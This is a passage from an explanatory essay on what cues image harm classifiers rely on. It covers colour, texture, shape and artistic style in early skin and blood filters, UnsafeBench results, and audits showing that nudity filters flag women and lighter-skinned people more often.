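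Vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and share information among all of them, did well, but the basic ViT was only slightly ahead of the retrained ResNet-50. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that such models can still separate an object from its background when researchers replace the textures at random. This shows that they can use shape, though they may also use texture.

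CLIP came closest to people in the shuffled condition, scoring 75.8% against their 76.3%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on captions makes a model rely more on meaning than on low-level cues. I would be cautious about that explanation because DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained without captions, reached 73.0%. CLIP also learned from 400 million image–text pairs, so the effect of language is hard to separate from the effect of more data.

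Some details of the test exaggerate the gap between people and networks. A network's answer counted only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas people only had to click the right category. When the researchers accepted each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape rather than 28%, and a modern CNN called ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75%. The ranking of the edits stayed the same.

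The cuts themselves also lower the score. As a control, the researchers drew the borders of a shuffled grid over unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with real shuffling. Shuffling clearly lowered the score further, but about half of the loss came from the lines, which interfere with the object's shape only where they cross an edge.

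The test with 16 categories may also understate how much models rely on texture. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include many similar animals, the average relative accuracy was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories. The exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and guacamole, which look much the same when cut into pieces.

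### Whether the edits did equal damage

When an edit removes a cue, accuracy can fall sharply either because the network relies heavily on that cue or because the edit destroyed a lot of useful information. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that Burgert and colleagues could not tell these two causes apart. Measuring the shape left in a picture doesn't solve the problem, because moving a picture five pixels to the side sharply lowers its shape score although people can still see what it shows.

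Their solution is to estimate how well an edited set of pictures still separates into categories. They describe every picture by a fixed set of numbers about its patterns and colours, without using the networks under test, and find the combinations of those numbers that best separate the categories in the original pictures. Separability is then

J = S_B / S_W

where S_B is the spread between the averages of different categories and S_W is the spread of pictures within each category. The damage done by an edit, which they call the Semantic Degradation Index, is

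SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_original

If an edit lowers J from 4 to 3, its SDI is 0.25. The researchers blurred images to remove texture and warped them to remove shape, using many strengths of each edit. They then compared blurs and warps with about the same SDI. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under the blur than under the warp, which reverses the earlier ranking and makes texture look more important than shape.

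These findings do not establish that the 2018 result was right. Jiang and colleagues changed both edits as well as the way of comparing them. They used a Gaussian blur where Burgert and colleagues had used an edge-preserving filter, and smooth warping where Burgert and colleagues had shuffled squares. A Gaussian blur softens edges, and at one typical setting it reduced one of the shape measures to 0.57, so some of the CNNs' loss of accuracy may have been due to the loss of shape. The SDI also depends on the numbers chosen to describe the pictures, which may miss information that a network uses. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the edits, models, dataset and description that they used.

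The evidence doesn't settle whether texture or shape matters more to CNNs in general, and the question may have no general answer. The results for colour are more consistent. At typical settings, greyscale conversion reduced accuracy less than any other edit for all ten models that Jiang and colleagues tested. CNNs kept 91% of their accuracy on average, and transformers kept 96%. However, the study did not match greyscale to the other edits by SDI, so it shows that the models can work without colour, but not that they use colour little relative to the information it carries.

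*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports networks trained to identify which image generator had made a picture. When the pictures used for training and testing were cut into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and the squares were shuffled, the networks were right 99.43% of the time. With squares of 8 by 8 pixels, they were right 92.49% of the time. Because the networks were trained on shuffled pictures, these results show how much information the small squares contain, not what a network trained on whole pictures would rely on. Squares that small might also be enough to tell ViSU's AI-generated unsafe images from its safe photographs.

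### Models that also use language

Guard models combine an image encoder with a language model, and either part could affect which cues matter. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the cue-conflict images to a range of vision-language models and asked them to choose the best description from a list. The models' shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74%, far above ResNet-50's 22% but well below people's 96%. CLIP, which many of the models use as their encoder, had a shape bias of about 60% on its own.

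In three models that could be examined more closely, the choice between shape and texture seemed to happen mostly in the language model. The encoder passed on information about both cues, but the language model was almost completely confident in one answer, and its second choice usually didn't match the other cue. The wording of the question had some effect. A search for effective prompts moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the problems with the cue-conflict images also affect these results. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that image encoders favour shape more on a similar test when they are trained with guidance from language.

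Newer models don't reliably ignore colour when told to. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) tested four frontier vision-language models on chest X-rays. A colour map assigns a colour to each level of brightness in a scan, so changing it alters the X-ray's appearance but not its medical information. The models' answers depended on the colour map even though the prompt told them to disregard colour. The analysis covers 20,880 answers and compares the effect with the variation from asking a model the same question again. A line in a guard model's policy such as "do not treat red as evidence of blood" might therefore not stop the model from relying on colour.

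Colour can help or hurt a model's accuracy, depending on the task. *ColorBench* (2025) converted pictures to greyscale and found that vision-language models used colour to some extent in most of its tasks, but that removing colour could improve accuracy in tasks with colour illusions or camouflage. These effects would partly cancel out in an average over all the tasks. The same could happen with a harm classifier if greyscale made it miss some injuries but stopped it from flagging ketchup as blood.

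Removing one cue can also introduce another. *Seeing Time* (2026) uses greyscale copies to test whether vision-language models treat pictures without colour as old. Similarly, a harm classifier trained on many black-and-white war photographs might give a greyscale picture a higher violence score, and a tester checking only average accuracy could miss this error.

### Medical scans and aerial photographs

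For harm classifiers, the most important finding of Burgert and colleagues is that reliance depends on the kind of pictures and the task. They ran the same suppression tests on ResNet-50 networks for everyday photographs, medical images and remote sensing (pictures of the ground from above), with five datasets in each domain. The datasets had different numbers of categories, so they adjusted relative accuracy for guessing:

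(A_edited − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

Here A is accuracy, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. The adjustment makes a big difference when there are few categories. Suppose a harm classifier is 90% accurate on a balanced set of safe and unsafe pictures and 60% accurate on greyscale copies. The simple ratio is 60/90, or 67%. Guessing would get 50%, so the adjusted ratio is 10/40, or 25%, which means the classifier has lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

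On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced performance by far the most, while smoothing and greyscale had little effect. In medical imaging, greyscale caused a large drop on most of the datasets, which include tissue samples, blood cells and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour to remove. Smoothing caused moderate losses on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on retinas and skin. In remote sensing, smoothing caused substantial losses on all five datasets, probably because farmland and housing look like repeating patterns from above. Removing colour also reduced performance on these datasets, while shuffling mattered less than it did for everyday photographs.

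These networks all had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the differences. But most of the main results for everyday photographs come from networks first trained on ImageNet, while the medical and remote-sensing networks were trained from scratch. Burgert and colleagues also tested the other combinations and found the same broad pattern, although in remote sensing, networks first trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less performance when texture or colour was missing and up to 7% more when shape was missing.

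An example from robotics shows that training can change how much a model relies on colour, even when the task stays the same. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a model that controls a robot arm succeeded at 81.2% of one set of tasks with normal camera images and at none of them in greyscale. On another set, a version trained with altered colours and lighting succeeded about 90% of the time with either kind of image. The tasks rarely required colour, so the first model had learned to depend on it unnecessarily. The second had learned to ignore colour altogether, which is a problem when an instruction identifies an object by its colour, such as a request for the red cup.

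None of these results shows what a harm classifier relies on. The 92% that a standard ResNet-50 keeps in greyscale comes from a task where colour is rarely decisive, since most people can recognise a car without it. Colour may matter more for detecting blood, as it does for examining tissue samples, than for detecting weapons, which may be more like naming everyday objects. If so, a classifier could depend heavily on colour for one category of harm and hardly at all for another, and a tester would have to measure each category separately.

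A large drop in greyscale would also not be enough to show a shortcut, because colour can be real evidence. The tester would still need to try safe pictures with similar colours, such as the ketchup stain. Both tests need only pictures and the scores the model returns, so outsiders can also try them on commercial moderation services.

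## Colour, texture and artistic style in harm classifiers

The first nudity filters relied on colour by design. *Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) described a program that searched pictures for large, smooth areas of skin colour and then tried to assemble them into a body. The program relied on the fact that skin varies little in hue, because its colour comes from blood, which is red, and melanin, which is yellow and brown. It also relied on skin having little texture, except on very hairy people.

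### How a skin filter works

Fleck and Forsyth, in *Naked People Skin Filter*, give the settings. The program takes the logarithms of each pixel's red, green and blue values, written L(R), L(G) and L(B), and calculates two differences:

Rg = L(R) − L(G)

By = L(B) − (L(R) + L(G)) / 2

Rg compares red with green, and By compares blue with yellow. Brighter light multiplies R, G and B by about the same factor. This adds the same amount to each logarithm, so the differences barely change. Plotted as a point on a graph, the two differences give the pixel's hue (the direction of the point from the origin, as an angle) and its saturation, or strength of colour (the distance from the origin):

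saturation = √(Rg² + By²)

For texture, the program smooths the brightness of the picture and measures how far the original departs from the smoothed version around each pixel.

The program counts a pixel as skin if its texture value is at most 5 and its colour falls within either of two overlapping ranges. The redder range has hues of 110 to 150 degrees and saturations of 20 to 60. The yellower range has hues of 130 to 170 degrees and saturations of 30 to 130, because melanin makes skin yellower and more saturated. Highlights on skin are nearly white and fail this test, so the program fills the gaps by marking any pixel if at least an eighth of the pixels around it passed. A picture passes the filter if the marked area covers at least 30% of it.

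Wood can easily meet these conditions. A light brown tabletop might have pixels with red, green and blue values of 181, 136 and 99. This gives a hue of about 148 degrees and a saturation of about 25, which is within the redder range. The picture passes if the wood is smooth and fills a third of it.

Fleck and colleagues tested the program on 138 pictures of naked people and 1,401 other pictures. The skin filter alone flagged 86.2% of the nudes and 7.4% of the others. Adding the second stage, which looked for limbs and tried to join them together, reduced these figures to 52.2% and 3.4%. Precision rose only from 53% to 60%, so most of the program's ability to pick out nudes came from colour and smoothness.

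Some of the false alarms came from things that look like skin, including wood, animal skin, bread and off-white walls. Others came from close-up portraits, where the filter correctly detected skin but wrongly treated a large area of it as nudity. The test included 58 pictures of clothed people, mostly showing their faces. The filter did not flag 50 of them, mainly because the faces took up too little of the picture, so cropping some of them more tightly could have reversed the result.

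Beach pictures can cause errors both because sand may resemble skin and because people in swimwear show a lot of real skin. Similar colours remained a problem after the early filters. *A Novel Pornographic Visual Content Classifier* (2021) describes a system that also recognises people, partly to tell them apart from sand and wood.

### Learning the colours from examples

Jones and Rehg, in *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection*, replaced the hand-set ranges with counts. They used 13,640 photographs from the web, containing nearly a billion pixels, and marked the skin in them by hand. They then counted how often each colour appeared as skin and as anything else. Their detector labels a pixel as skin if

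P(colour | skin) / P(colour | not skin) > θ

where θ is an adjustable threshold. Of all the colours that appeared as skin, 97.2% also appeared as something else, so no threshold could separate the two perfectly. The best version found about 80% of skin pixels and wrongly marked 8.5% of the others. Wood and copper-coloured metal caused dense patches of errors, for example in pictures of a kitchen and a railway track.

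Jones and Rehg used a small neural network to judge whole pictures from just seven numbers. Five described the picture's colours, such as the share of skin pixels and the size of the largest patch of skin. The other two were the picture's height and width, because they had noticed that adult images often have proportions that suit a standing or reclining figure. Proportions give almost no information about what a picture depicts, so this was a shortcut they chose openly.

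Jones and Rehg's detector caught 85.8% of adult images with a false positive rate of 7.5%, and its most common false alarms were close-ups of faces. The adult images came from a crawl that started at adult websites, and the safe ones from a crawl that started elsewhere. Jones and Rehg left out 6,082 harmless images from the first crawl. Their result therefore doesn't show how well the detector could tell explicit from harmless pictures on an adult website, where the harmless ones might also show a lot of skin.

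Later systems added more measurements. *Private Body Part Detection using Deep Learning* (Tabone, Bonnici and colleagues) reviews a 2011 method that combined skin detection with other colour and texture features, and lists a true positive rate of 93.63% and a false positive rate of 10.13%. It also lists a false negative rate of 6.9%, but true positive and false negative rates should add up to 100%, so at least one of these two rates is slightly off. *Skin Sheriff* (Platzer, 2014) used the sizes, shapes and positions of skin regions and reported catching 65.7% of nude or pornographic images with a false positive rate of 6.4%.

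Platzer described this as better than any previously reported result, although Jones and Rehg had caught 20 percentage points more with a similar false positive rate. Different test images could explain the contradiction, so the published rates are a poor way to rank these methods. According to a National Academies volume, people also usually report the experiments that make their work look good, and it is hard to know how well such a program would work on the open web.

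### Blood-coloured pixels

Developers of violence detectors tried the same approach with blood. *Violence Detection in Videos* (Tirupattur, 2016) reviews several of these systems. One compared the pixels in a film frame with a table of blood-like colours. Another combined colour with motion and classified a frame as violent if the blood-coloured region exceeded a set size. A third, called DOVE, classified pixels as skin, blood or neither, and labelled a scene violent if the areas of skin and blood changed sharply.

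Tirupattur built his own colour model by cropping small patches of blood from web images and counting their colours. His program then downloaded more pictures, using searches such as "real blood splatter", and added every pixel that already looked likely to be blood until it had at least a million. A red shirt in one of those pictures could have entered the model as blood. A second set of pictures, from searches such as "nature" and "cars", supplied the colours of everything else. The model scores each pixel as

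P(blood | colour) = P_b / (P_b + P_n)

where P_b is how common the colour is among blood pixels and P_n is how common it is among the others.

Suppose that a shade of red makes up 0.2% of blood pixels and 0.01% of other pixels. The formula gives a 95% probability of blood, but it assumes that half of all pixels show blood. If only one pixel in a thousand does, the correct probability is about 2%. Under either assumption, ketchup of the same shade gets the same score as blood.

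In sample pictures, the model marked bloody areas well. Tirupattur then trained a classifier on 14 measurements of those areas, such as their share of the frame and the size of the largest one. The classifier did no better than chance at recognising violence in test films. He blames a shortage of training scenes with a lot of blood. The amount of blood-coloured material may also have been a poor guide to violence in those films, since many fights involve no visible blood and many harmless scenes contain red objects.

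The full system combined blood colour with sound, motion and SentiBank, a set of 1,200 detectors for concepts such as "disgusting bug". Tirupattur chose the weight of each kind of evidence by trying many combinations. For scenes that contained blood, the best combination gave blood colour a weight of only 0.05 and SentiBank 0.95. For gunshots, blood colour had a weight of 0.45. Tirupattur suggests this is because scenes with gunshots often contain blood. If so, the system was using blood as a contextual cue for gunfire. But the blood classifier performed at chance on its own, so these weights may not mean much.

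### A desert and a basket of onions

In 2017, press reports described software used by London police that mistook desert scenes for nudity, an error similar to those of the early skin filters. Colour is the most obvious explanation, since sand can look like skin. But dunes are also smooth and curved, so a classifier that relied on texture or rounded outlines might have made the same mistake.

In 2020 Facebook rejected a Canadian garden shop's advertisement for onion seeds as "overtly sexual", as the BBC's *Why some onions were too sexy for Facebook* reported. The photograph showed Walla Walla onions piled in a wicker basket, with sliced onion beside it. The shop's manager guessed that the round shapes had suggested breasts or buttocks. Facebook apologised, restored the advertisement and confirmed its automated technology had made the error, but did not say what had caused it. The onions'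 colour or smooth surface could have contributed as much as their shape.

In both cases, a deployed system made an absurd mistake, but neither case shows which feature caused it. Testing colour would have required submitting the same pictures with the dunes recoloured blue or the onions recoloured green. The stories also can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happened, because news outlets don't report on the desert pictures that a filter correctly passes.

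### Sexual images without colour

Modern classifiers learn their own features, but some of their errors still involve skin. Tabone and colleagues trained a network to label body parts in small windows of explicit pictures, and they suggest that some of its mistakes came from harmless windows with large patches of skin. Their review also describes a 2018 network that took a summary of the picture's colours as an extra input and was 2.67% more accurate than an ordinary one. Colour can therefore still help a learned classifier, though the classifier may not need it.

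In *Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues reported that removing colour changed only 1.1% to 4.2% of unsafe verdicts on sexual images at three commercial moderation services. These services evidently don't depend on skin colour to recognise most such images, whereas the 1996 filter depended on it completely. In a grey picture, R, G and B are equal, so Rg, By and saturation are all zero, and no pixel counts as skin.

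Counting changed verdicts can miss large falls in the scores. The result covers only images that the services had already flagged. It shows that colour is rarely necessary for flagging a sexual image, but colour could still be enough to cause a false alarm. A service might recognise a naked body in grey and also flag a sand dune because of its colour. Testing grey copies of wrongly flagged safe images would show whether colour caused the false alarms.

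The result can't be extended to gore, because a pool of blood might look like oil or water in greyscale, while a naked body keeps its outline. If a service stopped flagging the greyscale picture of blood, it might have relied too heavily on red, or removing the colour might have removed the only visible sign that the liquid was blood.

### Photographs and generated images

Artistic style is a broader cue than colour, and UnsafeBench offers the most detailed evidence here on how it affects harm classifiers. Qu and colleagues took 11 categories of unsafe image from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, ranging from hate and violence to political content and spam. They turned these into 158 phrases and used them to search two collections. The labelled set contains 5,060 images from LAION-5B, which the study treats as real, and 5,086 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images,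 mostly from Stable Diffusion.

They tested five conventional classifiers. Three were Stable Diffusion's filter, Q16 and the *Unsafe Diffusion* checker. The other two, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, detect sexual images. NSFW_Detector is a small network on top of CLIP, and NudeNet is a convolutional network trained on about 160,000 images. They also tested three vision-language models, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, which are now several generations old. They asked each of these models three versions of the question and used the majority answer.

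The results are F1 scores:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe images that the classifier flags, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The table gives the scores for the sexual and violence categories, with a dash where a classifier isn't meant to cover the category. The last row shows the score for flagging every image, calculated from the numbers of safe and unsafe images.

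| F1 score | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violence, real | Violence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| *Unsafe Diffusion* checker | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
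| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Flagging every image | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.565 | 0.619 |

NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 were trained on real images, and all three did worse on generated ones. The *Unsafe Diffusion* checker was trained only on generated images and did much better on them. This suggests that the match between training and test images matters more than any difficulty common to all generated images. That match doesn't explain every result, since LLaVA also did much better on generated images. GPT-4V's overall score was almost the same on real images (0.712) and generated ones (0.707). The wording of the question had a larger effect, with an overall score of 0.61 when it asked only for "safe" or "unsafe" and 0.68 or 0.71 when it included the definition of the category.

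F1 depends on the share of images that are unsafe (last row) as well as on the classifier. In the sexual category, 69% of the real images and 61% of the generated ones were unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every image would score 0.06 lower on the generated ones. The difference has less effect on a more selective classifier. One that caught 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones in both sources would score about 0.85 on the real images and 0.83 on the generated ones, so the share of unsafe images alone probably doesn't explain why the score of Stable Diffusion's filter dropped by 0.11. In the violence category, the generated set had the larger share of unsafe images, which should have raised the scores, but Q16 and GPT-4V scored lower on it. Something else about those images must have caused the drop.

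In the category for shocking images, comparing Q16's scores on real and generated pictures can be very misleading, because 27% of the real pictures were unsafe, compared with 72% of the generated ones. Q16 scored 0.630 on the real pictures and 0.836 on the generated ones, but flagging every generated picture would have scored 0.835.

### Whether style is the cause

Qu and colleagues looked for an explanation by sorting the misclassified images into groups with similar CLIP embeddings and examining the most central image in each group. Among the generated images, they noticed painted or otherwise artistic pictures of nudity and violence that classifiers had passed as safe. They also noticed grids of four or nine small pictures. They concluded that the artistic style and the grid layout both made generated images harder for classifiers trained on photographs to judge. The generated images also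 tended to be noisier and more complex.

Looking at the errors alone can't establish that artistic style causes them. If most pictures on Lexica are artistic, most of the pictures that a classifier gets wrong will be artistic too, even if style has no effect. A better test would compare error rates for artistic and realistic Lexica pictures that show similar things.

The content of the two collections also differed. The same search phrase can bring up a news photograph in one and a fantasy battle in the other. In the shocking category, 27% of images were unsafe in one collection and 72% in the other. The CLIP embeddings of real and generated images were also clearly separate, but embeddings reflect both content and style, so the separation could come from either or both.

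Qu and colleagues' oil-painting experiment is better evidence about style because the content stayed the same. But it used only photographs that the classifiers got right, so accuracy started at 100%, and any edit that shifted the scores could only lower it. A useful control would be to redraw each picture as a photograph with the same generator and strength setting. If accuracy fell just as much, the redrawing itself would be the cause, not the painted look.

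The same experiment included grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 pictures, and accuracy generally fell as the grids grew. But if a classifier shrinks its input to 224 pixels across, each picture in a 4 by 4 grid is only 56 pixels wide. The classifiers may have failed because the details were too small, and the arrangement may have made little difference.

Qu and colleagues note that people disagree about whether unsafe content is still unsafe in a work of art. They chose to judge pictures by content regardless of style. If a developer deliberately labelled painted nudes as safe, the resulting classifier would fail this test even though it correctly followed the developer's policy.

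Style is a plausible cause of some of the errors, at least for classifiers trained on photographs. The benchmark can't show how large the effect of style is, because the two collections also differ in content and in the share of unsafe images.

### Noise, blur and poor light

Ordinary photographs are often blurred, dark or heavily compressed. A classifier may fail on such a picture because the harm is no longer visible, or because the cue it relied on has disappeared even though people can still see the harm.

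The early nudity filters had trouble with lighting. Jones and Rehg's detector tended to miss skin in shadow, and the filter in *Finding Naked People* missed large areas of washed-out skin. Its second stage could also fail when an arm or leg didn't stand out from the background. People can often still recognise a body in such pictures by its outline, but the filters failed because they depended on the colour or edges that the lighting had removed.

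Changing an image's contrast could also change the 1996 filter's result, even though changing brightness had little effect. One way to increase contrast is to scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and raise them to a power such as 1.5, which multiplies the differences between their logarithms by 1.5. Skin with a texture value of 4 would then have a value of about 6, over the limit of 5, so the filter would no longer count it as skin. This follows from the filter's formulas and is not evidence about learned classifiers.

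Qu and colleagues report one relevant test of learned classifiers, in which they added random noise to images that each classifier had labelled correctly, sampling 500 images three times. The five conventional classifiers still labelled at least 99.9% correctly, InstructBLIP at least 99.5% and LLaVA about 95%. This shows robustness only to very faint noise, because they limited the change to about 1% of the brightness scale, which people would hardly notice. A photograph taken in a dark room can have far more noise.

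The benchmark also leaves out the images that Qu and colleagues couldn't label, which made up 13% of the real images they had collected and 29% of the generated ones. The scores therefore describe performance on relatively clear pictures.

A tester could show the degraded pictures to people as well, to help tell whether a classifier misses them because the harm is no longer visible or because it relied on a shortcut. Suppose that a classifier catches 90 of 100 violent photographs, but only 55 after they have been blurred, and that people can still recognise the violence in 70 of the blurred versions. If the classifier caught 64 of those 70 before the blurring and 50 afterwards, the drop of 14 can't be explained by the blur hiding the violence from people. The classifier may have relied on a fine texture that the blur removed, or it may just be worse than people at recognising blurred objects.

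The tester should blur safe photographs too. If the classifier starts to flag them, the reason can't be that blurring removed evidence of harm, because safe photographs contain none. The classifier might have learned to treat blur as a sign of unsafe content because its training images included explicit pictures that websites had blurred.

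## Faces, clothing, food and settings mistaken for harm

A nudity filter that responds only to nudity should flag ordinary photographs of women about as often as those of men. Leu and colleagues tested this on three filters: a convolutional network, a small network trained on CLIP embeddings, and Stable Diffusion's filter, which also uses CLIP.

Leu and colleagues took photographs from COCO and from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a set of captioned pictures that a program collected from the web. Other researchers had already labelled the people in some of these pictures by perceived gender and skin tone. Leu's team kept only the pictures in which everyone had the same label, which left 11,106 from GCC and 11,628 from COCO for the gender comparison. They treated every picture as safe, so any flag counted as a false positive. As a control, they also ran the filters on 11,685 photographs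 without people.

| False positive rate (%) | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, GCC | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| CLIP classifier, GCC | 18.5 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter, GCC | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Convolutional network, COCO | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CLIP classifier, COCO | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter, COCO | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

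The CLIP classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of the GCC pictures of women and 0.66% of the pictures of men. Most of the women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. The gap was smaller on COCO but still more than sixfold. The convolutional network made far fewer errors, but it also flagged women several times as often as men. Stable Diffusion's filter had a small gap on GCC and none on COCO.

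The CLIP classifier made one error on the control photographs, which showed no people. The convolutional network flagged 10 of them and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 131. Some of these photographs presumably showed sand, wood or other things that the 1996 skin filter wrongly detected as skin, so a skin-like colour alone rarely triggers the CLIP classifier.

The paper contains a few slips. It gives the convolutional network's rate on the control pictures as 0.397%, but 10 out of 11,685 is 0.086%. According to its text, the CLIP classifier flagged children more often than any other age group, but its table gives 1.2% for children and 12.3% for people aged 15 to 29. Neither figure is reliable. The rates by gender imply that the CLIP classifier flagged about 795 GCC pictures, but the paper gives a total of 834. This discrepancy doesn't change the main result, because even if all 39 missing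 pictures showed men, the rate for men would rise only to about 1.2%.

### How gender could tip a verdict

More than 80% of the GCC pictures of women passed the CLIP classifier, so a woman's presence alone isn't enough to get a picture flagged, but it could still change the result in borderline cases. Suppose that in a hypothetical training set, 90% of the unsafe pictures show women and 10% show men, while 30% of the safe ones show women and 70% show men. A woman's presence then triples the odds that a picture is unsafe (0.9/0.3), and a man's divides them by seven (0.1/0.7).

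Two beach photographs, one of a woman and one of a man, might have other features that leave the odds even. If gender is independent of those features within each class, the odds become 3 to 1 (75%) for the woman's picture and 1 to 7 (12.5%) for the man's. At the threshold of 0.7 that Leu and colleagues used for this classifier, it would flag only the woman's picture. As with the red-only rule, a test set from the same source wouldn't reveal this.

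The CLIP classifier and Stable Diffusion's filter use CLIP encoders of the same size, but only the CLIP classifier has a wide gender gap. That suggests the gap comes mainly from the small network's training rather than from CLIP itself. Nobody can check this directly, because the classifier's developers haven't explained how they chose its training images.

The errors matter most when developers use a filter to clean training data. The GCC sample has 1.75 pictures of men for every picture of women. If a developer removed everything the CLIP classifier flagged, the ratio would rise to about 2.1.

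### Whether gender is the cause

The women and men in these photographs may also differ in clothing, pose and how closely the camera framed them. Leu and colleagues note that GCC's loose collection method may have let in more pictures that resemble NSFW material, and describe some of the flagged pictures as having a more sexually explicit tone. A stricter moderator might consider some of those flags correct.

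The settings differ too. Meister and colleagues could predict gender from COCO pictures even when the person was hidden. Hirota (2025) examined four common tests of gender bias in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, including the annotated GCC and COCO pictures, and found that hiding a tenth of the objects could distort the measured bias. Some of the audit's gap could therefore come from objects and backgrounds, such as handbags, beaches or studio backdrops.

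Comparing pictures of undressed women with pictures of undressed men can reduce this problem. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) ran three filters on artworks showing nudity and counted every flag as an error because the nudity was artistic. One filter flagged 8.3% of the works depicting women and 5.5% of those depicting men, and another flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. Both differences were statistically significant. The third filter flagged about 35% of each. These gaps are much smaller than the CLIP classifier's gap on GCC, which fits the idea that clothing and pose account for part of the CLIP gap. The comparison is rough because these are paintings and some of the other conditions differ too.

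Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, reused the annotated GCC photographs to compare similarity-based filters with vision-language models that give written reasons. Two of the models were stricter with pictures of men, and two others removed more pictures of women. The direction of the gap must depend partly on the model or its criteria for removal, since we would expect every filter to flag women more often if the only difference were that their pictures were more revealing. Written reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

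Leu and colleagues also noticed that many of the few men the filters flagged had features associated with femininity or gender nonconformity. This suggests that the filters may respond to appearance and not just to the settings in which women tend to be photographed. However, Leu and colleagues give no count of these men and do not compare them with the men the filters did not flag.

### Skin tone

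All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. Leu and colleagues advise caution about this result because their samples had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. Each rate for darker skin is based on only 1 to 20 flagged pictures.

Small samples make a rate less precise but don't bias it, so the warning matters more for some rows of the table than for others. On COCO, the convolutional network flagged 3 pictures of people with darker skin, while the rate for lighter skin would predict about 7, a difference that chance could easily explain. On GCC, Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 17 such pictures, while the lighter-skin rate would predict 54, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

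Differences in the mix of women and men can't explain Stable Diffusion's result either. Its rates on GCC were 5.5% for women and 4.1% for men. If only gender mattered, any group's rate would fall between those figures, but the rate for darker skin was 1.6%. The filter may respond to skin colour itself, or CLIP may place pictures of lighter-skinned people closer to concepts such as "nude" because they appeared together more often in its training data. Differences in clothing or setting could also contribute. The paper doesn't report results for gender and skin tone together, which would have helped narrow down the cause.

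### How Grad-CAM and RISE make a map

Leu and colleagues used saliency maps to find out which parts of a picture had led to a flag. These heat maps estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. They used Grad-CAM to make the maps for the convolutional network and RISE for the two CLIP filters.

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of numbers, which are large wherever the filter's pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM takes the grids from a late layer, usually the last one. It then calculates how fast the score would change if the number in each cell rose slightly, and averages the results over each grid to give that filter a weight:

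α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k,ij

Here y is the score, A_k,ij is the number in row i and column j of filter k's grid, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The map adds up the grids according to their weights and sets negative totals to zero:

map_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k,ij)

Suppose one filter responds to faces and has a weight of 2, while another responds to grass and has a weight of −1. A cell where the face filter gives 3 and the grass filter gives 0 gets 6 on the map. A cell where they give 0 and 4 gets −4, which is raised to 0. A program then stretches the grid over the picture and colours it from blue (low) to red (high). In the network design that Leu and colleagues tested, the last grid has only 8 by 8 cells. Each cell covers about 37 by 37 pixels, so the map can pick out a face but often not a mouth.

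RISE needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It hides random parts of the picture, records the score, and repeats this thousands of times with different masks. A pixel's importance is then the average score over the masks that left it visible:

S(x) = (1/(N · p)) Σ_i f(I · M_i) · M_i(x)

N is the number of masks and p is the chance that a mask leaves any given pixel visible. M_i(x) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel x visible and 0 if it hides it, and f(I · M_i) is the classifier's score for the picture under that mask. (In practice the masks have soft edges, with values in between.)

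As a simple example, a photograph divided into a face and a torso has four possible masks. The classifier gives 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 for the face alone, 0.1 for the torso alone and 0 when both are hidden. Averaged over the masks that show it, the face gets (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the torso gets (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The torso's average is much higher than its score alone because one of the two masks that show it also shows the face. The important measure is therefore the difference between regions of the same picture.

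### Women's faces, hands and sausages

Leu and colleagues examined pictures that the convolutional network had wrongly flagged with scores above 0.9. The recurring subjects were people eating, hands and women's faces. They couldn't tell whether the network had linked open mouths with sex or was just responding to close-ups, and they suspected the amount of bare skin played a large part.

The CLIP classifier's maps centred on the face in almost every picture, including the more sexual ones. In one picture of a woman beside a man wearing much less than she is, the map is reddest around her face. This map is the most informative because the classifier could have focused on the man's bare skin instead, but it is only one example.

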